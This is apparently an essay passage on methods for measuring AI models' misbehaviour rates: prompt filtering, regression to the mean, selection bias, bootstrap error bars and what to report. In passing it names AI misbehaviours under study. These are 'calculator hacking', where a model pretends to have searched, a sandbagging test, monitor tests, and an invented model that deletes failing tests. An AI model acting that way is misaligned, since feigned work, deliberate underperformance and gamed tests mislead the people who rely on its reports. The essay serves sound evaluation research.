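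OpenAI's test of gender bias converts scores on difficult prompts into an estimate for ordinary use. The test uses more than 600 prompts drawn from cases where an older model, GPT-4o-mini, showed high rates of bias. Because these prompts are about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, OpenAI divides each model's score by ten. This works only if every model's rate of bias falls by the same factor from the difficult prompts to ordinary ones.

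In the running pool, the model's true rates on the 41 worst prompts average 42.2%, about 4.2 times the pool's average, so an evaluator might divide future scores on those prompts by 4.2 to estimate the average over the whole pool. This would fail for a new model that has the same pool average but whose rates on individual prompts are unrelated to the first model's. The new model would score 10% on those 41 prompts, and dividing by 4.2 would give an estimate of 2.4%, when its real average is 10%.

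### Past failures or a representative sample

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compared predictions from the Challenging Prompts with predictions from a representative sample. Its main result was that, in the 13 cases where the misbehaviour rate in real traffic changed at least 1.5-fold, the Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 7 times and the representative sample 12 times.

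The full test covers 27 cases, from three releases and nine kinds of disallowed content. The figures over all of them were 16 and 20.

There were only 13 cases, and the two methods differed on only five of them. Three of those five concerned extremism, where every model scored 0% unsafe on the Challenging Prompts. This gave no predicted direction, so the researchers counted each of the three as a miss. Extremism was also very rare in real traffic, where GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 corresponds to about four conversations in a sample of roughly 200,000. Without extremism, the representative sample scores 9 out of 10 and the Challenging Prompts score 7 out of 10.

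The results for individual categories are more informative than the totals. The next table compares the share of unsafe responses on the Challenging Prompts with the rate per 100,000 turns in real traffic.

| Model | Hate, Challenging Prompts | Hate, real traffic | Violent wrongdoing, Challenging Prompts | Violent wrongdoing, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 1.8% | 35.2 |
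| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 4.1% | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 2.1% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | 2.9% | 15.9 |

For violent wrongdoing, the two measures moved in opposite directions at every release, although differences as small as 2.1% versus 2.9% could be noise. For hate, they moved in the same direction each time. But from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the unsafe share on the Challenging Prompts halved while the rate in real traffic more than tripled. Changes in what people asked could explain part of that rise. We would also expect this pattern if newer models had got better at the old failures and developed new ones.

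The researchers also tried to predict the actual rates for GPT-5.4. To turn a Challenging Prompts score into a rate, they fitted a line on a logarithmic scale to the scores and real rates of three earlier models. A simpler baseline assumed that each rate would match the previous model's. This baseline covered 20 categories, including kinds of deception for which there were no Challenging Prompts. The table shows how often the representative sample came closer to the real rate.

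| Change in the real rate | Closer than the Challenging Prompts | Closer than the previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All categories | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

Overall, the representative sample was no better than reusing the previous model's rates. It did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score on the researchers' main measure of error was slightly worse. Its advantage over the Challenging Prompts is less certain than it first appeared. The researchers had counted 8 wins out of 9 before they found an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates. They corrected the error after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the final result as confirmatory.

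For the first row, the researchers selected only categories whose rate had changed at least 1.5-fold, so the simple baseline, which forecasts no change, was wrong by at least that much in every one. This makes the baseline look worse than it was across all categories, and nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much. The row is still worth reporting, because large changes matter most to a company deciding whether to release a model.

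OpenAI attributes the weakness of traditional tests to unrepresentative prompts, chosen because models had misbehaved on them before. The study doesn't isolate regression to the mean, which would require the old model's recorded failures and new rollouts from both the old and new models on the same prompts. Comparing the old model's recorded failures with its new rollouts would show the effect of chance, and comparing the two models' new rollouts would show the difference between the models. Chance probably isn't the main cause here, since the prompts were chosen without using outputs from models released later.

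### An identical-model test on real traffic

The researchers ran an identical-model test on their representative sample. They took conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment, had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the resulting misbehaviour rates with those in real traffic. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap beyond sampling noise had to come from differences between the simulation and real use, such as web tools that behaved differently.

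These differences caused most of the largest errors. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Without the errors from the simulated environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

GPT-5.2's rate of calculator hacking in real traffic was 11.0 per 100,000. An evaluator who compared that with GPT-5.4's simulated rate of 1.7 would have reported a more than sixfold improvement, but the rate in real traffic tripled shortly afterwards. Running both models in the same simulation avoids comparing a simulated rate with a real one, although it can't correct the forecast.

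OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5-fold. It also says that its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Prompts chosen for past misbehaviour are still needed for these rarer behaviours, especially when a single failure could do serious harm.

### Why new rollouts are not enough for a different model

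New rollouts remove the effect of chance, but prompts chosen for one model's failures also have higher true misbehaviour rates for that model. Another model may not have those higher rates.

Suppose models A and B are equally safe, and each has the running pool's distribution of true misbehaviour rates. Their true rates are identical on a random half of the prompts and unrelated on the other half. The evaluator picks the 250 prompts on which A has two to eight bad rollouts out of ten. On these prompts, A misbehaves in 31.5% of the rollouts used for selection and 24.4% of new rollouts, while B misbehaves in 17.2% of its rollouts.

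B seems to be better by 14 points. About half of that gap comes from chance and disappears when the evaluator runs A again. The other 7 points remain however many new rollouts the evaluator samples, because A does misbehave more than B on these prompts. The test leaves out other prompts on which B misbehaves more than A.

Retraining can cause the same problem when evaluators test a safety fix. If retraining moves some failures to different prompts without changing the average rate, the retrained model resembles B. It will do better than the old model on the old model's failures, even if the evaluator reruns both. Testing a random sample of the prompts where the old model behaved well would reveal the new failures.

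The advantage reverses when the evaluator deletes the prompts on which A misbehaves. On the 547 prompts where A had no bad rollouts, A's true rates average 3.3% and B's average 6.7%. B would seem to misbehave twice as often as A, although the two models are equally safe over the whole pool.

### Evidence on filtering against one model

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They removed test questions that simple classifiers could answer correctly from one model's internal representation of the text. They repeated the procedure with 18 models on four sets of language questions, including MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

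Filtering with a stronger model made the remaining questions harder for nearly every model. Most models got 80–90% of the full MNLI set right, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Rankings also changed with the choice of filter model. No model rose in the rankings when the researchers used it as the filter, and all but the weakest fell several places.

The stronger filters also kept more questions whose answers human annotators had disagreed on, which is another reason to check the hardest prompts for faults.

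A more recent paper, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), uses 11,990 four-option multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. The unwanted behaviour is picking the right option without seeing the question, which suggests that the wording of the options gives the answer away.

Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only each question's answer options, in eight random orders. Ovcharov rejected any question that Haiku answered correctly at least five times, a score that guessing would reach 2.7% of the time. Haiku answered 1,419 questions correctly all eight times, while guessing would be expected to produce about 0.2 such questions. The filter kept 8,128 questions.

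In a later run on the kept questions, Haiku picked the right option 20.4% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% right without seeing the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32.0%. Ovcharov tested more models in November 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

Haiku's low score came from a separate run, so regression to the mean doesn't fully explain it. The filter had removed the questions that Haiku could exploit and left many that stronger models could.

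The filter found real faults. In a sample of the rejected questions, 11 of 12 other models chose the right option 52% to 79% of the time without seeing the question. On the kept questions, 10 of the 12 scored at most about 1.5 points above what they would get from their habit of favouring certain answer positions. The filter was good enough for most of these models, but the strongest could still use clues that Haiku had missed.

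Models that tended to pick the same options as Haiku also lost more from the filter. The correlation between agreement with Haiku and the gap between rejected and kept questions was 0.89. It fell to 0.58 without one weak model that nearly always picked the first option. Ovcharov advises filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller set, but doesn't test how well this works.

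### A search for bias that found none

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, looked for a similar advantage in a safety test and didn't find one. They generated 3,350 harmful questions about medical ethics in Japanese and put each to five models from different families. They kept the 1,935 questions that at least two of the models refused, then had other models turn those questions into longer conversations meant to wear down a model's resistance. This selection could have favoured the five families, because some of their models had already refused each question.

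Only Claude Sonnet 4 was in both the filter and the final test. It scored 9.06 out of 10 for safety, below the 9.36 of Claude Opus 4.1, which wasn't in the filter. The 15 models from the five families averaged about 1.1 points higher than three models from outside them, but a test comparing the models gave a p-value of 0.30. Two of the families scored below the outside models.

This is only weak evidence that the filter had no effect. Opus may be a safer model than Sonnet, so its higher score doesn't show how Sonnet would have done on questions chosen without it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that three outside models are too few to rule out remaining bias. A more direct test would be to repeat the selection without one model family and check whether that family's score changes, as Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues did for their attack prompts.

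There are also good reasons why any bias might be small here. At least two models had to refuse a question for it to enter the set, and the final conversations differed from the questions used in the filter. Phang and colleagues and Ovcharov each filtered with one model at a time and tested on the same questions that had passed, so that model's peculiarities could affect their results more.

### Which prompts to use for a comparison

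An evaluator comparing two models can test each on its own filtered set, test both on a set filtered using one reference model, combine the two models' filtered sets, or skip filtering. The table shows the results of these designs for models A and B, which are equally safe, with the "2 to 8" filter. All the rates come from new rollouts.

| Prompts used | Number of prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
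| Whole pool, no filter | 1,000 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Each model's own set | 250 each | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| A's set for both models | 250 | 24.4% | 17.2% |
| Set chosen by a third model, equally similar to both | 250 | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Union of A's set and B's set | 390 | 18.6% | 18.6% |

Separate sets give the right answer here only because the two models are equally safe. When models differ, separate sets hide much of the difference, just as difficulty bins based on each model's own rates do. Models that average 5%, 10% and 20% over the pool would score 21.5%, 24.4% and 30.3% on their own sets. The number of prompts that pass the filter (122, 250 and 490) would reflect the difference far better.

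Some experiments have to use a separate set of prompts for each model. In OpenAI's monitor tests, for example, the problems that pass the filter vary from model to model, so the results measure how well the monitor does on each model's eligible problems. If two models' scores differ, the cause may be the models or the problems, so the evaluator should also compare the models on the problems that pass for both.

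An evaluator can compare models on the same prompts by choosing ones on which a reference model misbehaved. The results support a conclusion about which model does better on those prompts. They are a fair guide to which model is safer overall only if neither is much more similar to the reference than the other. The reference shouldn't be one of the models being compared, and the old version of a model is an especially poor reference for judging the new one.

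The union treats both models alike, since it includes the prompts on which each has middling rates. It can show which model misbehaves more on prompts that are informative for at least one of them. But it is fair only to the models whose rates were used to select it. A third model, just as safe as A and B but with unrelated failures, would score 10% on their union and seem much safer. To include it fairly, the evaluator would have to add the prompts on which the third model has middling rates and run A and B on them too.

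Building the union also requires running both models on the whole pool, and those runs already give a precise comparison of the two models' average misbehaviour rates. So the union is worthwhile only if the evaluator will test variants of the same two models many times, or needs prompts that produce both good and bad behaviour.

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 as coding agents inside the company by having both models continue the same unfinished tasks. Some of the tasks came from GPT-5.4's work and others from that of an early version of GPT-5.5, so the comparison didn't depend only on situations that the older model had got into. GPT-5.5 showed slightly more misbehaviour in several categories, nearly all of it minor.

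Without a filter, the comparison measures the difference between the models' average misbehaviour rates on the pool, which a random sample can estimate with fewer prompts. It makes sense for a company that tests a series of models to use a fixed set of past failures to check whether known problems have returned, and a random sample to check whether misbehaviour has become more or less common overall. The two scores should stay separate because a model can improve on one and get worse on the other.

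## Error bars and what to report

A figure such as 24.4% needs an error bar, and how wide it should be depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. The examples below use the running pool of 1,000 prompts, with ten selection rollouts per prompt, the "2 to 8" filter, and ten held-out rollouts on each of the roughly 250 prompts that pass.

### What could have come out differently

The table shows how much uncertainty comes from each of three sources. The pool's writers could have written 1,000 other prompts of the same kind, a different set of prompts could have passed the filter if the selection rollouts had been rerun, and the held-out rollouts could have produced higher or lower rates.

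| What could have been different | Standard error from this alone |
|---|---|
| The prompts in the pool | 0.7 points |
| The selection rollouts, and so which prompts passed | 0.5 points |
| The held-out rollouts | 0.8 points |
| All of these together | 1.2 points |

The combined figure is the square root of the sum of the squares.

If the evaluator repeated the selection on the same pool, about 93 of the 250 kept prompts would fail the second time, and about as many others would replace them. An interval that treats the 250 prompts as fixed reflects only random variation in the held-out rollouts and runs from about 22.8% to 25.9%. The interval that includes everything in the table is wider, from about 22.0% to 26.7%.

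For a plain average, the evaluator can estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the kept prompts' held-out rates by the square root of the number of kept prompts. Here, 19 points divided by the square root of 250 gives 1.2 points. This works because each prompt passes or fails on its own results, so the spread among the kept prompts already includes the effect of chance on which prompts passed. It doesn't work if passing depends on the other prompts, as it does when the evaluator keeps the worst tenth.

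The narrower interval is correct only for a claim about those 250 prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so evaluators should say which one they mean.

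In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for performance on the same 99. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

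The same mistake does less harm on the kept prompts, where treating all 2,500 held-out rollouts as independent gives an error bar of 0.9 points instead of 1.2. Zhou and colleagues' models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so most of the variation was between problems. A filter removes most prompts that give the same result on every run.

Extra rollouts are therefore worth more after filtering. On the programming problems, unlimited reruns would narrow the median model's interval by only 14% compared with a single run. On the kept prompts, the standard error is 2.7 points with one held-out rollout each, 1.2 with ten, and 0.9 with an unlimited number. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the most economical number of runs per prompt:

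√[(w/v) × (cost of a prompt/cost of a rollout)],

where w is the average of p(1 − p) and v is the variance of the true rates. For the kept prompts, w is 0.165 and v is 0.0195. Finding one of them takes 40 selection rollouts, since 10,000 rollouts yield 250 prompts, so the formula recommends about 18 held-out rollouts per kept prompt. That assumes the evaluator can get more candidate prompts for free.

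### Prompts that share a source

All these figures assume that the prompts are independent, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation of their variance formula. Many pools don't meet this assumption because they contain variations on a few templates, or tasks from a few software projects.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested the effect on maths questions generated from templates. As the questions came from fewer templates, the true spread of scores tripled, but the ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide. The share of 95% intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 54%.

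The usual remedy is to resample whole templates instead of single questions. With ten templates of ten questions each, this raised the share to 85%. Resampling this way can't help when there are very few sources. In a similar test on coding tasks, the share was 91% with eight repositories of five tasks each, but zero with one repository of 40 tasks.

The choice of what to resample also affects comparisons between models, and can make them more certain. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) placed 13 models in the leading group when it resampled single tasks, but only four when it accounted for tasks sharing a repository. This is probably because a difficult repository lowers every model's score together, which leaves the differences between models intact. An evaluator comparing two models should draw the same prompts for both in every resample, as Zhou and colleagues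 do.

### The two-level bootstrap

Some scores have no convenient formula for the standard error. Bürger and colleagues, for example, keep only cases where a feature has a large enough effect, and then divide by that effect. To get an error bar they use a two-level bootstrap, following Guan and colleagues. It resamples the prompts, then the rollouts within each prompt, and repeats the filter every time:

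1. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some prompts appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each drawn prompt, resample its selection rollouts with replacement, handling the runs with and without the feature separately. Do the same with its held-out rollouts, and never mix the two batches.
3. Recalculate every effect from the resampled selection rollouts and every score from the resampled held-out ones.
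4. Apply the filter again, so that some prompts that passed before now fail and others get in.
5. If more than five prompts pass, record their average score. Otherwise, mark the repeat as undefined.

They do this 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the recorded averages is the standard error.

Repeating the selection inside each resample is an established idea. For each resample, *Resampling-based methods for biologists* reselects the stream measurements that best predict fish numbers, because new data might lead to a different choice.

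The method also needs held-out rollouts on the rejected prompts, since some of those prompts will pass the filter in some repeats. An evaluator who split every prompt's rollouts already has these, but one who ran new rollouts only on the kept prompts should use the shortcut above or resample whole prompts with their results left intact.

With few rollouts, the two-level bootstrap also exaggerates the uncertainty, because the observed rates already include sampling noise and resampling the rollouts adds more. In the running pool, with ten selection and ten held-out rollouts on every prompt, it gives a standard error of about 1.4 points when the correct figure is 1.2. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also describes this kind of bootstrap as more conservative than resampling whole clusters. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations,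 the excess was under 5% of the interval's width because results varied much more between problems than between runs of the same problem.

The extra randomness also makes the filter sort prompts less accurately in the repeats than it did originally. A prompt with two bad rollouts in ten passes again in 62% of repeats, though it would pass only 47% of the time on ten new rollouts. A prompt with no bad rollouts would pass 7% of the time on new rollouts but never passes in a repeat. As a result, the repeats average about 22.3% instead of 24.4%. The evaluator should therefore center the interval on the original estimate, using the standard error, rather than take an interval directly from the repeats.

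For the same reason, the share of repeats in which a prompt passes poorly predicts whether it would pass again. *Selection of variables for multivariable models* found a much larger error of this kind in a simulation of statistical model selection. The procedure picked the correct model 18.8% of the time, but the bootstrap estimate of that rate averaged 2.4%.

### When to withhold a score

Bürger and colleagues report a score for a feature only if at least 90% of the repeats produce one. Suppose six of a set's 100 prompts pass comfortably and the rest fail comfortably. The set meets the requirement of more than five, but a resample will often contain five or fewer passes, so only about 56% of the repeats produce a score. About ten comfortable passes are needed to reach 90%.

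The standard error comes only from the repeats that produced a score, so it leaves out those in which the result disappeared. When there are many of those, the error bar understates the uncertainty. The minimum of more than five prompts is there because a model may react oddly to the wording of one prompt, and Bürger and colleagues want evidence that a feature matters across many.

When Guan and colleagues at OpenAI compare prompts with and without an addition, they withhold the result if fewer than 10% of the problems qualify. For their other tests, they require at least three examples of the behaviour.

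The 10% rule works only with a strict filter, such as OpenAI's current one. Only about 1% of problems with no effect would pass that filter by luck, so if 10% of problems pass, most of those probably show a real effect.

An evaluator can reasonably require both a minimum percentage and a minimum number of problems to remain after filtering. The minimum number matters for small tests, since ten per cent of a 40-problem test is only four problems, too few for a stable average. The minimum percentage matters for large ones. Five per cent of 10,000 problems is 500, enough for a precise average, but the result then describes an unusual part of the test.

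When too few prompts qualify to compute a score, the number that did qualify is still worth reporting. In OpenAI's sandbagging test, the qualifying share fell below 10% because the added warning had almost stopped affecting the model's answers, which a gap in the graph alone would not show.

The number of prompts kept can be more informative than the misbehaviour rate, as the comparison of separately filtered models showed. But a set can also shrink because the model has started to misbehave almost every time, pushing prompts above the upper cut-off. Evaluators should therefore report separately how many prompts fell below the lower cut-off and how many rose above the upper one.

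### Checks on a finished evaluation

A reader with access to the model can test a published result for much less than it cost to produce.

The first step is to compare the misbehaviour rates on the selection and held-out rollouts. With ten selection rollouts and a pool like the one in the running example, the held-out rate should be about 7 points lower. If the two rates are nearly equal, the prompts' true rates may differ widely, or the evaluator may have split the rollouts after filtering. A much larger drop than expected suggests that the model, its settings or the grader changed between batches.

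If the report gives only one rate, a reader can check it by rerunning a few dozen of the kept prompts, chosen at random. Forty prompts with ten rollouts each give a standard error of about 3 points, which is usually small enough to tell a true average of 24.4% from a published 31.5%.

The next step is to rerun a random sample of the rejected prompts. In the pool used as the running example, rerunning 75 of them with ten rollouts each would give a misbehaviour rate of about 5.2%, give or take 1.1 percentage points. A rate near zero would mean the filter discarded little of interest. A rate close to that of the kept prompts would mean the filter had separated kept from rejected prompts mostly by chance, as it would in the pool where every prompt has a true rate of 10%.

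An evaluator who has published the counts and has held-out rollouts for any added prompts can test slightly different cut-offs without running new rollouts. About 109 of the 250 kept prompts have exactly two bad rollouts, which puts them at the lower cut-off. The next table shows how moving the cut-offs changes the misbehaviour rate on new rollouts and the effect of a warning that lowers every prompt's log-odds of misbehaviour by 0.5.

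| Bad rollouts out of 10 on kept prompts | Rate without the warning | Fall in the rate with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 18.0% | about 32% |
| 2 to 8 | 24.4% | about 30% |
| 3 to 7 | 29.9% | about 29% |

The rate changes a lot, as expected, but the warning's proportional effect barely changes. If moving the cut-offs slightly made an effect like this disappear or reverse, the finding would depend on a few borderline prompts.

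### What to state

There is little official guidance on reporting misbehaviour rates. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026, but that document does not cover tests of how models tend to behave.

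Much of its advice on measuring abilities still applies. It tells evaluators to adjust their methods on separate data from the data they report, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". It also asks them to record which settings they tried and discarded and which company hosted the model, since different hosts may run the same model in ways that change its behaviour.

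For a filtered evaluation, a reader needs to know:

- how many prompts the pool contained, where they came from, and whether groups of them share a template or source
- how many rollouts each prompt got for selection and for measurement
- which model's rollouts selected the prompts, with its version, settings and the date
- the cut-offs, written as counts, and whether the evaluator fixed them before seeing any results
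- how many prompts passed, and how many failed at each end
- whether any selection rollouts also count towards the headline figure, and if so, what correction the evaluator applied
- the misbehaviour rate over the whole pool before filtering
- what the headline figure estimates, and which sources of chance its error bar includes

If the evaluator reweighted the prompts, the list should also include the difficulty mix and the effective sample size. A file with each prompt's counts from both batches is more useful than any of these summaries, because readers can use it to move the cut-offs and calculate their own error bars. Evaluators can usually publish these counts even when the prompts are too dangerous to publish.

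All of this fits in a paragraph. Here is an invented example for a coding model:

> The team wrote 1,000 coding tasks, each from a different project, to test whether Model M deletes failing tests. On 1 March it decided to keep tasks with two to eight bad rollouts out of ten. From 2 to 4 March it ran Model M (version 3.1, temperature 1) ten times on each task. The filter kept 246 tasks and rejected 753 with fewer than two bad rollouts and one with more than eight. On 5 March the team ran each kept task ten more times with the same version and settings. Model M deleted tests in 24.1% of these new rollouts, with a standard error of 1.2 points that accounts for variation in the choice of tasks. This figure excludes the rollouts used for selection, in which the rate on the kept tasks was 31.2%. The rate over all 1,000 tasks before filtering was 9.8%. The 24.1% applies only to tasks of this kind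 that pass the filter and does not estimate how often Model M deletes tests in ordinary use.
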